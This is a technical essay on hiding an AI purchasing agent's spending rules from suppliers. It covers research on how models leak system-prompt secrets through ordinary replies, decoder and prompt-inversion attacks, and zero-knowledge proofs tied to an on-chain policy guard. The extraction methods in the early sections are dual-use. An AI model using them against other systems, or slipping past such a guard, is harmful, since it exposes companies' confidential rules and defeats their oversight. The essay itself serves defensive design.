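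In an easier test with five options, a single list was enough to pick the right one 79% of the time. Telling the model not to let the password affect its numbers lowered this to 60%, and warning it of an audit for leaks lowered it to 44%, still above the 20% expected by chance. The difference from Fairoze and colleagues' results may come from the models, or from the wording, since telling a model to ignore the password differs from giving it a longer list of ways it must not disclose it. A company would have to test its own wording on its own model.

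Suppression also cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B, the main model Bhardwaj and colleagues used, included the PIN in about 2% of its lists, whereas a random choice of ten even numbers would include it at most 0.2% of the time. A secret can leak whether the model writes it too often, as here, or avoids it, as long as it changes the replies.

According to Mann, Saxena and Tandon's *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), telling a model to avoid a concept may not make it neutral about that concept, because the model has to represent the concept internally in order to suppress it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a suppressed concept remains detectable in a model's internal state, though less so than one the prompt mentions without asking the model to suppress it.

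Training may increase leakage too. Fairoze and colleagues compared successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-32B-Think. After practice, their decoder had 2.91 bits of uncertainty left about a two-digit secret for the version without instruction training, and 1.37 bits for the finished model. A blind guess would leave 6.64 bits. The comparison covers only one model, and its training was not specifically about secrecy. But it raises the possibility that the training which best protects a prompt from direct extraction makes inadvertent leakage worse.

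### Secret words in stories

Secret words can leak in a similar way. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. Given the word "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A second model then read two stories and guessed which one was written by a model with a particular secret word. The word never appeared in a story, but the second model guessed correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

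When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the secret word, most of them wrote stories that were conspicuously unrelated to it. The guesser was then wrong much more often than it would have been by chance. For GPT-5.4, it was right only 8.8% of the time, so anyone who reversed its guesses would have been right 91% of the time. Under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, but not the one whose secret word was "lighthouse".

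With the stronger instruction, guessers with up to 20 tries named the word outright in only 2 of 210 cases, down from 45. Short jokes leaked nothing, mainly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly found no leakage when they limited the random numbers to 1 through 10, which made the lists nearly identical.

### How much of this applies to a policy?

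The spending cap is probably the most exposed part of the purchasing policy, since it is a short number with few likely values. But the attack by Fairoze and colleagues requires that the attacker know how many digits the secret has, and that the prompt designate a particular value as secret instead of just asking the model to be discreet.

The first requirement would do little to stop an attacker, who could train one decoder for three-digit caps, another for four-digit caps, and so on. The second matters more. Exact recovery of a two-digit secret was 49% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for Opus when the secret was labeled a "secret code" in a less cluttered context. It fell to 1% and 3%, where chance was 1%, when the secret was listed as an account PIN in a file of personal notes, with six other numbers in the context. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still leaked the PIN 60% of the time. A system prompt with two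 purchasing rules and 40 supplier names is more like the cluttered file than the isolated code, so the risk would depend heavily on the model.

In one respect the experiments may understate the risk, because the models never had to use the secret codes, while a purchasing agent must act on its spending cap. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent that negotiates an insurance premium with a private budget of $3,000. A zero-knowledge proof keeps the insurer from learning the budget directly, but the insurer can infer it because the agent makes large concessions at first, then smaller ones, and stops close to $3,000. Adding randomness to the offers reduced the accuracy of such inferences by 43–50%, and the agents still reached a deal in 90% of negotiations.

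With the blocklist, a supplier would want to find out whether its own name is listed, not recover digits. The closest evidence is another test by Fairoze and colleagues, in which a classifier judged from Opus's routine writing whether each of 15 personal facts about one user was in the context. It detected 64% of the facts that were present but wrongly reported 32% of those that were absent. A classifier with the same error rates would flag about 26 of the 40 blocked suppliers and about 1,580 of the other 4,960. Being flagged would raise a supplier's chance of being on the list from 0.8% to only 1.6%. More conversations could improve the estimate if the errors were independent.

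Fairoze and colleagues' method needs a finite set of possible answers, so it cannot reconstruct free text, and they did not test it on a long ruleset. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) tried to reconstruct system prompts of about 200 tokens from answers to normal questions, such as requests for examples of what the assistant could do. They recovered the gist of many prompts but seldom the exact wording. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this and other earlier methods on 500 system prompts, and none recovered any prompt exactly.

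The gist of a policy may be of little use without the numbers and names. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov also point out that their method would miss an instruction that takes effect only when the user types a certain keyword, because ordinary answers would not reflect it. A rule about an unusual kind of purchase could stay hidden for the same reason until someone attempted such a purchase.

### The confinement problem

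The general problem is much older than language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing the data on. Blocking its access to files and messages is not enough, because the program's owner still needs a copy of the customer's bill, and the program could encode some of the data in the amount. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel, and used "covert channel" for anything not meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

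In the purchasing example, the agent is the program, the policy is the private data and the suppliers are the outsiders. Lampson was worried about programs that leak data deliberately. The models in these experiments showed no sign of leaking on purpose, but his remedies do not depend on whether a leak is deliberate.

The most thorough remedy is masking, in which the customer decides everything that goes into the channel. The purchasing company could let the agent choose only what to buy and have ordinary software write to suppliers in fixed wording after a fixed delay. This agrees with the finding that replies that hardly vary do not leak. But the agent could not then negotiate, and its choice of what to buy could still reflect the policy.

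An easier remedy is to accept some leakage and limit how much information the agent's replies can carry. If the agent must choose from 16 standard replies, each one carries at most 4 bits. A whole-dollar cap below $10,000 takes about 13 bits to specify, so four replies could in principle reveal it. The full blocklist takes about 332 bits, so revealing it would require more than 80 replies.

Limiting the number of leaked bits does not necessarily limit the harm. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues that one bit can be the most damaging part of a record, such as whether someone is likely to default on a loan. Whether a supplier is on the blocklist is also a single bit. Schroeder de Witt is concerned with agents that can identify the most damaging bit and send it. When leakage is inadvertent, the agent does not need this ability, because the attacker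 chooses which question to train a decoder to answer.

A separate policy engine avoids much of this problem, because an agent that has never read the cap cannot reflect it in its replies. The agent can still learn about the cap from the engine's verdicts, and so can a supplier who sees which payments go through.

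## How can a proof confirm a decision without showing the rules?

The research literature usually writes *c* for the commitment, *x* for the action, *y* for the verdict and *f* for the policy. The random data that went into the commitment is *r*. For each payment, the policy engine proves to the seller that it knows *f* and *r* such that

*c* = Commit(*f*; *r*) and *y* = *f*(*x*).

Without the first equation, the company could make up a new policy for each payment, such as a $1 cap for a supplier it wants to refuse. Without the second, it could commit to a careful policy and then ignore it. Both equations must use the same *f*, or the company could commit to one policy and run another.

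The random data *r* protects the company rather than the seller. If the company published a plain hash of a whole-dollar cap below $10,000, anyone could hash all 10,000 possible caps in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. Adding a long random number, called a salt, before hashing prevents this because a guesser would have to guess the salt too. Hashing the cap together with the blocklist would also make guessing hard, but not for a former employee who remembers the blocklist.

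### Checking a $1,800 payment

The company first has to write the check as a circuit, a computation expressed as arithmetic equations, because a proof system cannot run an ordinary program. The equations use addition and multiplication in a finite field, here the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a large prime. Results that go past either end wrap around, like hours on a clock.

Comparing two numbers is awkward in a finite field because the field has no negative numbers. The difference 2,500 − 3,100 is *p* − 600 rather than −600, and *p* − 600 is an ordinary field element, so no equation can directly state that a difference is not negative.

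The usual solution is to show that the difference is small. For an $1,800 payment it is 2,500 − 1,800 = 700, and in powers of two

700 = 512 + 128 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4.

The prover supplies 14 secret values *b*₀ to *b*₁₃ as part of the witness, and the circuit checks that

- *b*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ − 1) = 0 for each of them, so each is 0 or 1;
- *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + … + 8,192*b*₁₃ = cap − amount.

Fourteen bits can only represent numbers from 0 to 16,383. In one commonly used field, *p* is a 254-bit prime, so *p* − 600 has 77 digits and is too large for 14 bits. The company therefore cannot prove that a $3,100 payment is within the cap.

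The field has to be much larger than the range of amounts. With *p* = 10,007, the difference 2,500 − 3,100 would wrap around to 9,407. That fits in 14 bits, so the company could "prove" that $3,100 was under its $2,500 cap.

### Showing that a supplier is not on the list

Say the payment goes to supplier 731. The simplest method is to show that 731 differs from each of the 40 blocked numbers. In a finite field every number except zero has an inverse, so for each entry *e* the prover supplies a number *w* with (731 − *e*)*w* = 1. If 731 were on the list, one difference would be zero and no *w* would satisfy the equation.

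This takes one multiplication per entry, which is fine for 40 suppliers but slow for a fraud list with a million names. For a long list, the company can sort the entries and add a number at each end, outside the range of real suppliers. It then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root. The commitment fixes the root along with the cap.

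Suppose that 688 and 742 are neighbours on the sorted list. Without revealing either number, the prover shows that

1. both entries lead to the committed root, from adjacent positions on the list;
2. 731 − 688 − 1 = 42 and 742 − 731 − 1 = 10 each fit in a small number of bits, so 731 lies strictly between them.

731 falls between two neighbouring entries on a sorted list, so it is not on the list. With a million entries, the prover needs about 20 hashes for each neighbour instead of a million multiplications. For 40 entries, the simpler multiplication method probably takes less computation, because one hash requires many more equations than one multiplication.

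This only works if the list is sorted. If the list ran 688, 742, 731, the neighbouring entries 688 and 742 would enclose 731 even though 731 was also on the list. The company could then prove that the supplier was absent today and present tomorrow with the same commitment. To rule this out, the company also has to prove that each entry is smaller than the next. It can do this once, when it publishes the commitment.

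### Denying a $3,100 payment

To deny a $3,100 payment, the prover can show that 3,100 − 2,500 − 1 = 599 fits in 14 bits. The prover subtracts the extra 1 because the policy allows a payment of exactly $2,500. That payment would give −1, which does not fit.

However, this proof would tell the seller that the cap was the reason for the denial. To hide the reason, the circuit can combine both rules into one verdict. The prover supplies a secret bit *u*, which is 1 if the payment is over the cap and 0 otherwise, and the circuit checks that

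(1 − *u*)(cap − amount) + *u*(amount − cap − 1)

fits in 14 bits.

| Payment | Result if *u* = 0 | Result if *u* = 1 | Only value that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,800 | 700 | −701 | *u* = 0 |
| $3,100 | −600 | 599 | *u* = 1 |

The two results always add up to −1, which is *p* − 1 in the field. Two 14-bit numbers cannot add up to that much, so the company cannot choose *u* freely, because at most one value can pass. A second bit, *v*, records in a similar way whether the supplier is on the blocklist. The verdict is *y* = (1 − *u*)(1 − *v*), where 1 means allow and 0 means deny. The seller of the $3,100 item learns that *y* = 0 but not which bit caused it.

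Gabbay gives a general method for turning logical conditions into polynomials, in which 0 stands for true and any positive number for false. The condition *s* = *t* becomes (*s* − *t*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Addition works for "and" because two non-negative numbers add up to zero only if both are zero.

That holds for ordinary numbers, which Gabbay uses for simplicity, but not in a finite field. Modulo 13, for instance, 2² + 3² = 0, so two false conditions would add up to a true one. A working circuit has to keep the conditions as separate equations or combine them more safely, such as with random weights.

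### One secret rule for everyone

So far, the seller knows that the policy has one cap and one blocklist, and only the number and the names are secret. A company may want to hide the policy's form as well. In *Efficient Functional Commitments*, Boneh, Nguyen and Ozdemir (2021) showed how to commit to a secret function *f* and later prove that *f*(*x*) = *y* for a public *x* and *y*, while revealing nothing else about *f*. Their method, a function-hiding functional commitment, works for any arithmetic circuit up to a fixed size. They suggest using it for bail decisions, credit scores and online rankings, where people want to know that the same secret process applies to everyone.

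A talk on *Improving the Efficiency of Function-Hiding Functional Commitments*, later work by Daza, Montes and Ràfols, gives the example of a lender that scores two customers, Alice and Bob, with a secret formula. If both customers' proofs pass when checked against the same commitment, the lender must have used the same formula for both.

This only works if Alice and Bob know they have the same commitment, so the lender has to publish it somewhere both can see. Even with the same commitment, the lender can still treat them differently. In the purchasing example, the supplier's number is part of the input, so a single function can contain a special rule for supplier 731.

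Many proof systems already compress a circuit into a short key for checking proofs, and it is tempting to use that key as the commitment. Daza and colleagues list three obstacles:

- The prover might make the key dishonestly. Normally anyone can recompute it from the public circuit, but here only the prover has the circuit.
- Ordinary zero knowledge hides the witness but not the circuit. In the formal definition, the simulator that fakes the exchange is allowed to see the circuit. Hiding the function requires a simulator that can manage without it, a property called index privacy.
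- The circuit might not define a function at all.

Mohnblatt's *Functional Commitments* illustrates the third obstacle with a circuit that checks whether *x*² + *y*² = 100. For *x* = 0, both *y* = 10 and *y* = −10 pass. The prover can choose either after seeing *x*, and the verifier cannot detect that both pass because the circuit is hidden. A dishonest purchasing company could commit to a circuit whose only condition is *y*(*y* − 1) = 0, which requires the verdict *y* to be either allow or deny. It could then prove either verdict for any payment. The unsorted blocklist allows the same kind of cheating, but less obviously.

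When the circuit is public, the seller or an expert can inspect it for such gaps. When it is hidden, Boneh and colleagues add a separate zero-knowledge proof, called a proof of function relation, that exactly one output satisfies the committed circuit for each input.

One version of this proof relies on the circuit's shape. List all its values in order: the inputs, then the intermediate results, then the outputs. Each value *z*ᵢ after the inputs must come from an equation of the form

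*k*ᵢ*z*ᵢ = (weighted sum of earlier values) × (weighted sum of earlier values),

where *k*ᵢ is not zero. The inputs then determine the first new value, which helps determine the next, and so on to the output, so the prover never has a choice. It proves that the hidden circuit has this shape without revealing the weights. The circle equation does not fit, because it requires *y* · *y* = 100 − *x*², where *y* appears on the right-hand side of its own definition.

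The bit check used for the $1,800 payment does not fit either, since *b* · *b* = *b* also defines a value in terms of itself. The company can avoid this problem by taking the payment amount as a list of bits in the public input and building the bits of the cap into the circuit. It can then compare them one position at a time using only addition and multiplication. The company could also avoid needing a proof of function relation by publishing a fixed interpreter, a program that takes any policy as data.

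Proofs in Boneh and colleagues' design were about 21 kB long. Daza, Montes and Ràfols reduced this to under 1.6 kB in *Improving Function-Hiding Functional Commitments* and made the proofs faster to produce and check. The older design needed about twice as many polynomials to hide the circuit, and it could not use the plain form of KZG, a compact type of commitment to a polynomial. Daza and colleagues instead mix random numbers into the encoding of the circuit, so that the values a proof discloses reveal nothing about the circuit. The smaller size matters on a public blockchain, where storage is expensive, but a seller who checks a few payments would hardly notice it.

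Namboothiry's *Revealable Functional Commitments* adds the option of disclosing part of the function. A government could commit to a bail algorithm, publish the part that scrambles each defendant's name, race and gender with a hash, and keep the rest secret. It would have to prove both that the published part belongs to the committed function and that no unpublished part uses the unhashed values. Without the second proof, the secret part could still use a defendant's race even though the public part hashes it.

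### Secret prices and hidden mechanisms

Economists have a similar problem with secret reserve prices. Goethe once tried to find out what a publisher would pay for his work by leaving a secret minimum price with his lawyer, who leaked it to the publisher. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells this story and replaces the lawyer with a cryptographic commitment and zero-knowledge proofs.

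Their method for a single price, which compares the bits directly instead of subtracting, would also work for the spending cap. It uses two random public numbers, *g* and *h*, from a system in which finding the power of *g* that equals *h* is supposed to be infeasible. The company writes its cap in binary. For each bit, it picks a fresh random number ρ and publishes *g*^ρ if the bit is 0 or *h*^ρ if it is 1. Either way the result is a uniformly random element of the system, so it reveals nothing about the bit. Passing off the same value as both a 0 and a 1 should be infeasible, because a company that could do so could also find that power.

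The company shows that the cap is at least as large as the payment by comparing the two numbers in binary. Wherever the payment has a 1, the cap must have a 1 in the same position or in some earlier position where the payment has a 0.

In binary, a cap of 12 is 1100 and a payment of 9 is 1001. Both have a 1 in the first position. The payment also has a 1 in the last position, where the cap has a 0, but the cap has a 1 in the second position, where the payment has a 0. For each 1 in the payment, the company proves that at least one of the relevant commitments is a power of *h*, without revealing which. Swapping the roles of 0 and 1 gives a proof in the other direction. According to Canetti and colleagues, the calculations are light enough to run on a smartwatch.

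A general theorem covers any mechanism, which in economics means a rule for turning people's reports into an outcome. The rule's owner can commit to the whole rule, prove chosen facts about it in advance, and later prove that each outcome follows from it, all without disclosing the rule. In one example, a seller commits to two hidden prices and proves that the first is no higher than the second. If it were higher, buyers would have a reason to lie about what they would pay.

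The method can also handle rules that involve chance. Suppose the purchasing policy sends a secret percentage of payments to a human for review. The seller would want to know that the company had not singled it out. The company commits to a random number, the seller replies with its own, and the two are combined bit by bit. The company then proves whether the result falls below its secret threshold. The result is random if either side chose its number at random. The seller learns whether this payment was selected but not how often the company selects payments.

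### Policies written as logical formulas

A policy can also be written as a logical formula, built from statements that are either true or false. This form is more useful for claims about every possible payment than for a single verdict. A formula is satisfiable if some combination of true and false values makes it true, and that combination is the proof. Proving that a formula is unsatisfiable requires deriving a contradiction from it. The standard rule, called resolution, takes "*q* or *A*" and "not *q* or *B*" and concludes "*A* or *B*".

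The cap rule, for example, can be written "not allowed or not over the cap". For a $3,100 payment, "over the cap" is true, so resolution gives "not allowed". Assuming "allowed" then produces a contradiction, so the policy cannot allow the payment.

ZKUNSAT, a protocol published in 2022, checks such a derivation without revealing it. It encodes each line as a polynomial whose roots stand for the statements in that line, so a resolution step becomes an equation between polynomials. The verifier learns the number of steps and the size of the longest line.

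The main limitation is memory, as Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*. On 510 derivations from a 2002 competition for logic solvers, ZKUNSAT finished 220 and ran out of its 32 GB of memory on the other 290. It accepts only steps that combine exactly two lines, so it has to store many intermediate results. Letting it check longer chains of steps at once raised the total to 281 but revealed the length of each chain. To hide the lengths, Karthikeyan and colleagues padded or split the chains so that they were all the same length. With a length of 16, they verified about 62% more derivations than the original ZKUNSAT.

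ZKUNSAT keeps the derivation secret but assumes the formula is public. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026) point out in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* that if the formula is secret too, a dishonest prover can add "*q*" and "not *q*" to it. The prover can then derive a contradiction whatever the rest of the formula contains. A company could use this to "prove" that its hidden policy never allows payments above $10,000, even if the real rules have no cap.

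Shen and colleagues fix this by dividing the formula into a secret system and a public property. For the purchasing policy, the public part would be "the company allows a payment above $10,000". The prover has to show that

- the secret part is satisfiable on its own, so it contains no planted contradiction;
- the secret and public parts together are unsatisfiable;
- the two parts share only agreed variables, such as the amount and the verdict.

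The method was tested on chip designs, not spending policies. A chip vendor could prove that its secret circuit does the same thing as a public specification, but this would reveal the size of the proof and the number of gates. For a policy, the equivalent leak would be roughly how long and complicated the rules are. The check also would not catch a policy that is consistent but useless, such as one that denies everything.

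Spending rules contain numbers, which true-or-false logic handles clumsily. In *ZKSMT*, Luick, Kolesar and colleagues add integer arithmetic, so a rule such as "amount ≤ 2,500" can be written directly. They found that a general-purpose proof system took almost two hours to check a six-step derivation. Their specialized system was more than 1,000 times faster on formulas from a software-verification tool, and it checked a 200,000-step derivation in about three hours. ZKSMT leaks slightly more than ZKUNSAT, because the verifier also learns how often the derivation uses each type of step. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) extends resolution proofs to formulas with "for all" and "there exists".

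For a single payment, evaluating the policy and proving the result is much easier. These logical methods are worthwhile for a claim such as "no payment above $10,000 can ever pass", which would otherwise require a separate proof for each possible payment. ZKUNSAT and the systems based on it are also interactive, and the verifier holds a secret key, so the proof convinces only the verifier who takes part. Karthikeyan and colleagues mention a non-interactive alternative, but it needed about ten times as much memory in some tests.

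### What happens if someone breaks the mathematics?

The commitment and the proofs must protect the company by hiding its policy. They must also protect the seller by preventing the company from changing that policy or proving a false verdict.

Namboothiry defines a commitment as perfectly hiding if commitments to any two messages have exactly the same distribution. Even someone with unlimited computing power could then learn nothing from the commitment about which message it contains. But any such commitment could have come from any policy, so it cannot also be perfectly binding. It holds the company to its policy only because finding a different policy that matches the commitment would take too long.

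Groth16, a widely used proof system that Jens Groth published in 2016, has a similar tradeoff. Its zero-knowledge property is perfect, but its soundness depends on assumptions about what is hard to compute with elliptic curves. It also needs a one-time setup that uses secret random numbers, which someone has to delete afterwards. Anyone who kept them could prove false statements, but could not use them to extract a policy from an honest proof.

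If someone breaks the elliptic-curve assumptions behind Groth16 in 20 years, perhaps with a large quantum computer, they could forge proofs, and sellers would have to stop accepting new ones. An old proof would still be good evidence if a reliable timestamp showed it predated the break. It would also still hide the policy, because every policy that fits the commitment and the verdict would have produced proofs with the same distribution.

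However, the seller also has the commitment, which may be weaker than the proof. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) explains that a plain KZG commitment stays secret only while discrete logarithms are hard to compute, which is also what protects *x* in Schnorr's protocol. An attacker could save such a commitment today and attack it when discrete logarithms become easy to compute. The table compares the options.

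| Method | What keeps the policy secret | What stops the company cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Bit commitments from Canetti and colleagues | Nothing needs to be assumed | Discrete logarithms are hard |
| Groth16 proofs | Nothing needs to be assumed | Elliptic-curve assumptions hold, and someone deleted the setup secret |
| Plain KZG commitments | Discrete logarithms are hard | A related problem is hard, and someone deleted the setup secret |
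| Salted hash | The hash hides its input, and the salt is long | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash |

A company whose blocklist must stay secret for decades should therefore check the commitment as carefully as the proof system. Even the unconditional guarantees hold only if the company's random numbers are unpredictable. If an attacker can guess the random number ρ used in a bit commitment, they can compute both *g*^ρ and *h*^ρ and see which one the company published.

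## How is a proof tied to one agent's action?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the rules from the seller, but it doesn't stop the agent from revealing them. If the purchasing agent still has the $2,500 cap in its system prompt, the seller can try to extract it. The company has to move the policy out of the agent's context window and into a separate policy engine.

The engine then also has to make the proofs. A prover needs the witness, which here is the policy, so an agent that made its own proofs would need access to the policy. *ERC-8366*, a draft standard for spending policies on the Ethereum blockchain, makes the agent the prover. In ERC-8354, the draft by Fatonie and colleagues, a policy engine makes the proofs, and the agent never receives the policy.

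Many agents can read files and run commands, so the engine should run somewhere the agent's tools cannot reach. It should also return only the verdict and the proof, because an error message such as "payment exceeds the $2,500 limit" would put the cap in the agent's context window.

### From a proposed payment to an executed one

Ethereum can run small programs called smart contracts, which hold money and pay it out under fixed conditions. Suppose the purchasing company keeps its budget in one. Under ERC-8354, an $1,800 payment to supplier 731 would go through these steps:

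1. The agent asks the policy engine for permission to make the payment.
2. The engine, which does not run on the blockchain, applies the secret rules.
3. If the rules allow the payment, the engine returns a verdict and a proof.
4. The agent sends both to the contract that holds the money.
5. That contract hashes the payment it is about to make and compares the result with a hash in the verdict.
6. A second contract, the guard, checks the verdict and the proof. If they pass, it marks the verdict as used and the first contract pays the supplier. If any check fails, the whole transaction fails and no money moves.

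The requester does not have to be an AI. When a reviewer asked, Fatonie and colleagues agreed that a wallet or an ordinary program could use the same system.

The verdict is a short public record, and every field in it is part of the proof's public input. The proof is therefore valid only for those exact values. Someone who extended the expiry time by one second would need a new proof. Each field prevents a different kind of misuse:

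| Field | What it fixes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's identity number | One agent uses another's permission |
| Policy domain | The organization that keeps the rules | A verdict from a lenient organization passes where a strict one's rules apply |
| Policy root | A hash that fixes the rules in force | The engine applies old or invented rules |
| Action commitment | A hash of the exact payment | Permission to pay $1,800 becomes permission to pay $18,000 |
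| Executor | The only address that may use the verdict | Someone copies a pending verdict and uses it first |
| Expiry | The time when the verdict lapses | An agent saves a permission and uses it months later |
| Nullifier | A single-use number | One permission pays the supplier twice |
| Decision | Allow or deny | Someone presents proof of a refusal as permission |

A refusal also includes a code for its type. The interface that Ethereum Improvement Proposals published with the draft has separate codes for an action that a rule forbids, an action that no rule permits, and a policy that the engine could not evaluate. These codes help a company decide how to respond, but they also reveal a little about the rules to outsiders.

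The action commitment is a hash of seven items: the blockchain, the policy domain, the agent, the recipient, the amount, a hash of any further instructions, and a counter. The counter lets the company repeat an order. Without it, two payments for the same $1,800 item would have the same hash and the same nullifier, and the guard would reject the second as a replay.

The circuit calculates the nullifier from the domain, the agent, the action commitment and the counter, so the engine cannot choose it. If the engine could pick any number, it could issue several verdicts for one approved payment, and each would look unused.

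The circuit also uses two kinds of hash. The action commitment uses keccak256 because Ethereum contracts do. The policy commitment uses Poseidon, which takes far fewer equations in a circuit than keccak256. A keccak256 hash is 256 bits long, too long for a 254-bit field, so the circuit splits the hash into two halves before calculating the nullifier from them.

### Stolen and misapplied verdicts

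Transactions usually wait in a public queue before Ethereum processes them, and anyone can copy a verdict from that queue. A thief who copied one could not redirect the $1,800, because the action commitment fixes the recipient. But without the executor field, the thief could use up the verdict before the agent did. If the contract paid whoever submitted the verdict, the thief would also get the money.

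The agent can still let someone else submit a verdict, for example so that another party pays the transaction fee. The executor authorizes this by signing that exact verdict. A stranger who copies the signed verdict and submits it first would only pay the fee for the same $1,800 payment.

The draft is weaker at step 5. The guard's checking function receives the verdict and the proof but not the payment, so the contract that holds the money must compare the hashes. A contract that skipped the comparison could accept the $1,800 verdict and then pay any amount to anyone. During development, one author called leaving the comparison to each contract "a footgun". Fatonie and colleagues responded by defining one standard format for an action and one way to hash it. This stops two programs from hashing the same payment differently, but a developer could still forget the comparison.

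The identity check is also limited. The guard looks up the agent's number in a public registry only if the policy domain has named a registry. Finding the number shows only that the agent exists, so the engine has to check that the request came from that agent.

A verdict also covers only one action, so a supplier could still split an order to stay under the cap. Fatonie and colleagues leave running totals to another draft, ERC-8312, which the company would also need in order to track how much of an agent's authority it has already used.

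### Permission and execution

An agent's software could get permission for one request and then carry out another, so Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat evidence of execution separately. ERC-8354 mostly prevents this for payments on the blockchain by checking the verdict and paying the supplier in the same transaction, so if either step fails, both do.

A company that pays by bank transfer does not get this protection automatically. Its payment server could check the proof and send only the payment it covers, but the seller would then have to trust the server. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest adding evidence from a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement of which code it ran. They have not built this part.

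### One interpreter for every policy

Each circuit comes with a verification key, a short value that the guard needs to check the circuit's proofs. If the circuit takes the cap and the blocklist as part of the witness, the company can raise the cap or block another supplier without changing the key. But a new kind of rule, such as a ban on Sunday payments, requires a new circuit. If the company built the numbers into the circuit, even a change from $2,500 to $2,600 would require a new one.

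Each new circuit has a new key, which someone has to install on every blockchain where the agent makes payments. Fatonie and colleagues consider this disqualifying for rules that change weekly. Their draft instead requires the company to prove that it ran a fixed interpreter. The interpreter reads the policy from the witness, so a new rule changes the policy root but not the key.

A simple interpreter might have room for 20 rules, each made up of a field, a type of comparison and a value. The purchasing policy would use two of them:

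- amount, at most, $2,500;
- supplier, not on list, the root of the blocklist.

The company would fill the other 18 slots with rules that every payment satisfies. To ban Sunday payments, it would replace one of these with "day, not equal to, Sunday" and publish a new commitment. The seller could not tell from the proof how many slots contained real rules.

This flexibility makes the proofs more expensive. A circuit cannot skip equations that a particular policy does not need, so it has to carry out every type of comparison for every slot. If there are four types, with results *r*₁ to *r*₄, it then picks the right one by calculating

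*s*₁*r*₁ + *s*₂*r*₂ + *s*₃*r*₃ + *s*₄*r*₄,

where the *s* values are secret bits and exactly one of them is 1. With 20 slots, this interpreter makes 80 comparisons for each payment, whereas a circuit built for the purchasing policy makes two.

The interpreter could also be an ordinary program running on a zkVM, such as SP1 or RISC Zero. A zkVM's circuit describes a simple processor, so it treats the program as data too. This makes the interpreter easier to write, but proving each step of a processor generally takes more computation than proving a purpose-built circuit.

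Fatonie and colleagues think the extra computation is worthwhile because it runs only on the company's own computers, while changing keys would affect everyone who checks the proofs. That is a good argument for fraud rules that change form every week, but a weaker one for the purchasing company, which may change its numbers often but its types of rule only once a year. A circuit with the cap and blocklist in the witness would probably suit that company better.

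A fixed interpreter is also easier to inspect. If it is public, a seller's expert can check it once for gaps, such as a failure to require a sorted blocklist. Under the draft, a rule change must not change the key, so a new key means the company has replaced the interpreter and the expert should check again. The registry publishes every key change, but it does not show whether the company has replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, because both would run on the same interpreter.

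The interpreter was still a plan on 5 August 2026, when Fatonie and colleagues wrote that their working code proved a compiled circuit, which they had criticized in the draft. The circuit checked only whether an action was on a committed list of permitted actions. The entries were hashes of exact actions, so the purchasing company would have had to list every permitted payment in advance, down to the amount and the counter. The draft nevertheless calls this circuit an interpreter. Since the code did not yet handle richer rules, it could not show how much more computation a real interpreter would need.

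### How long does a withdrawn rule keep working?

When the company changes its policy, the policy root changes too. ERC-8354 keeps the main record on one blockchain and copies the root to the others, where it may arrive late. The guard accepts an old root for a fixed period after its replacement to avoid rejecting valid verdicts during this delay.

Say this period is one hour, as in the project's tests, and the company adds supplier 731 to its blocklist at 10:00. The agent already has a verdict from 9:55 that allows an $1,800 payment to this supplier. If the verdict expires at 10:30, the agent can use it until then. If it expires at noon, the agent can use it only until 11:00, when the guard stops accepting the old root. An engine that kept applying the old rules could also issue new verdicts until 11:00.

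If the period were zero, the change would take effect as soon as the new root arrived, but verdicts would fail whenever the copies did not match. Fatonie and colleagues advise companies to publish the period as a promise of how quickly they can withdraw a permission. For agents that may be hostile, they suggest a period shorter than the time the slowest blockchain takes to add one block, even though some payments would then fail.

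In an emergency, the company can revoke its whole policy domain. The guard then rejects all verdicts from that domain, including those for harmless payments, and the project's code has no way to reverse the revocation. Guards on other blockchains must also receive notice of the revocation, and in August the project had not yet finished a test deployment across several blockchains.

The agent cannot pay for anything without a verdict, so it also depends on the policy engine being online. Longer expiry times let the agent keep working through a short outage, but withdrawn permissions also stay valid for longer. According to Fatonie and colleagues, no setting avoids both problems.

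Longer expiry times would also be of limited help, because each verdict is for one exact payment and the agent can stock up only on verdicts for payments it has already decided to make. In the project's example contract, the counter goes up by one with every payment, so the agent has to use its verdicts in order. If it drops a planned payment, the later verdicts stop matching the counter.

### Has the draft changed since August?

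Fatonie and colleagues opened the draft for discussion on 24 July 2026 and changed it considerably over the following weeks. The first version of the code made seven checks on each verdict. The draft now requires nine, with the guard also confirming that the decision agrees with its code and that the agent exists in any registry the domain has named. In late August the proposal joined Ethereum's official collection, where it remains a draft.

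By 21 September, Fatonie and colleagues had accepted the case for several additions but left them to later proposals. One is a separate flag that would show whether a domain with no agent registry on record never named one or named one and later withdrew it. An outsider cannot tell which happened from the current record, and the guard skips the identity check in both cases.

Another addition would be a "hold" for actions that need a person's approval. A hold would count as a denial until someone released that exact action. One commenter gave the example of an agent's request to let a new party withdraw tokens from the company's account. The request itself moves no money, but it may allow unlimited withdrawals.

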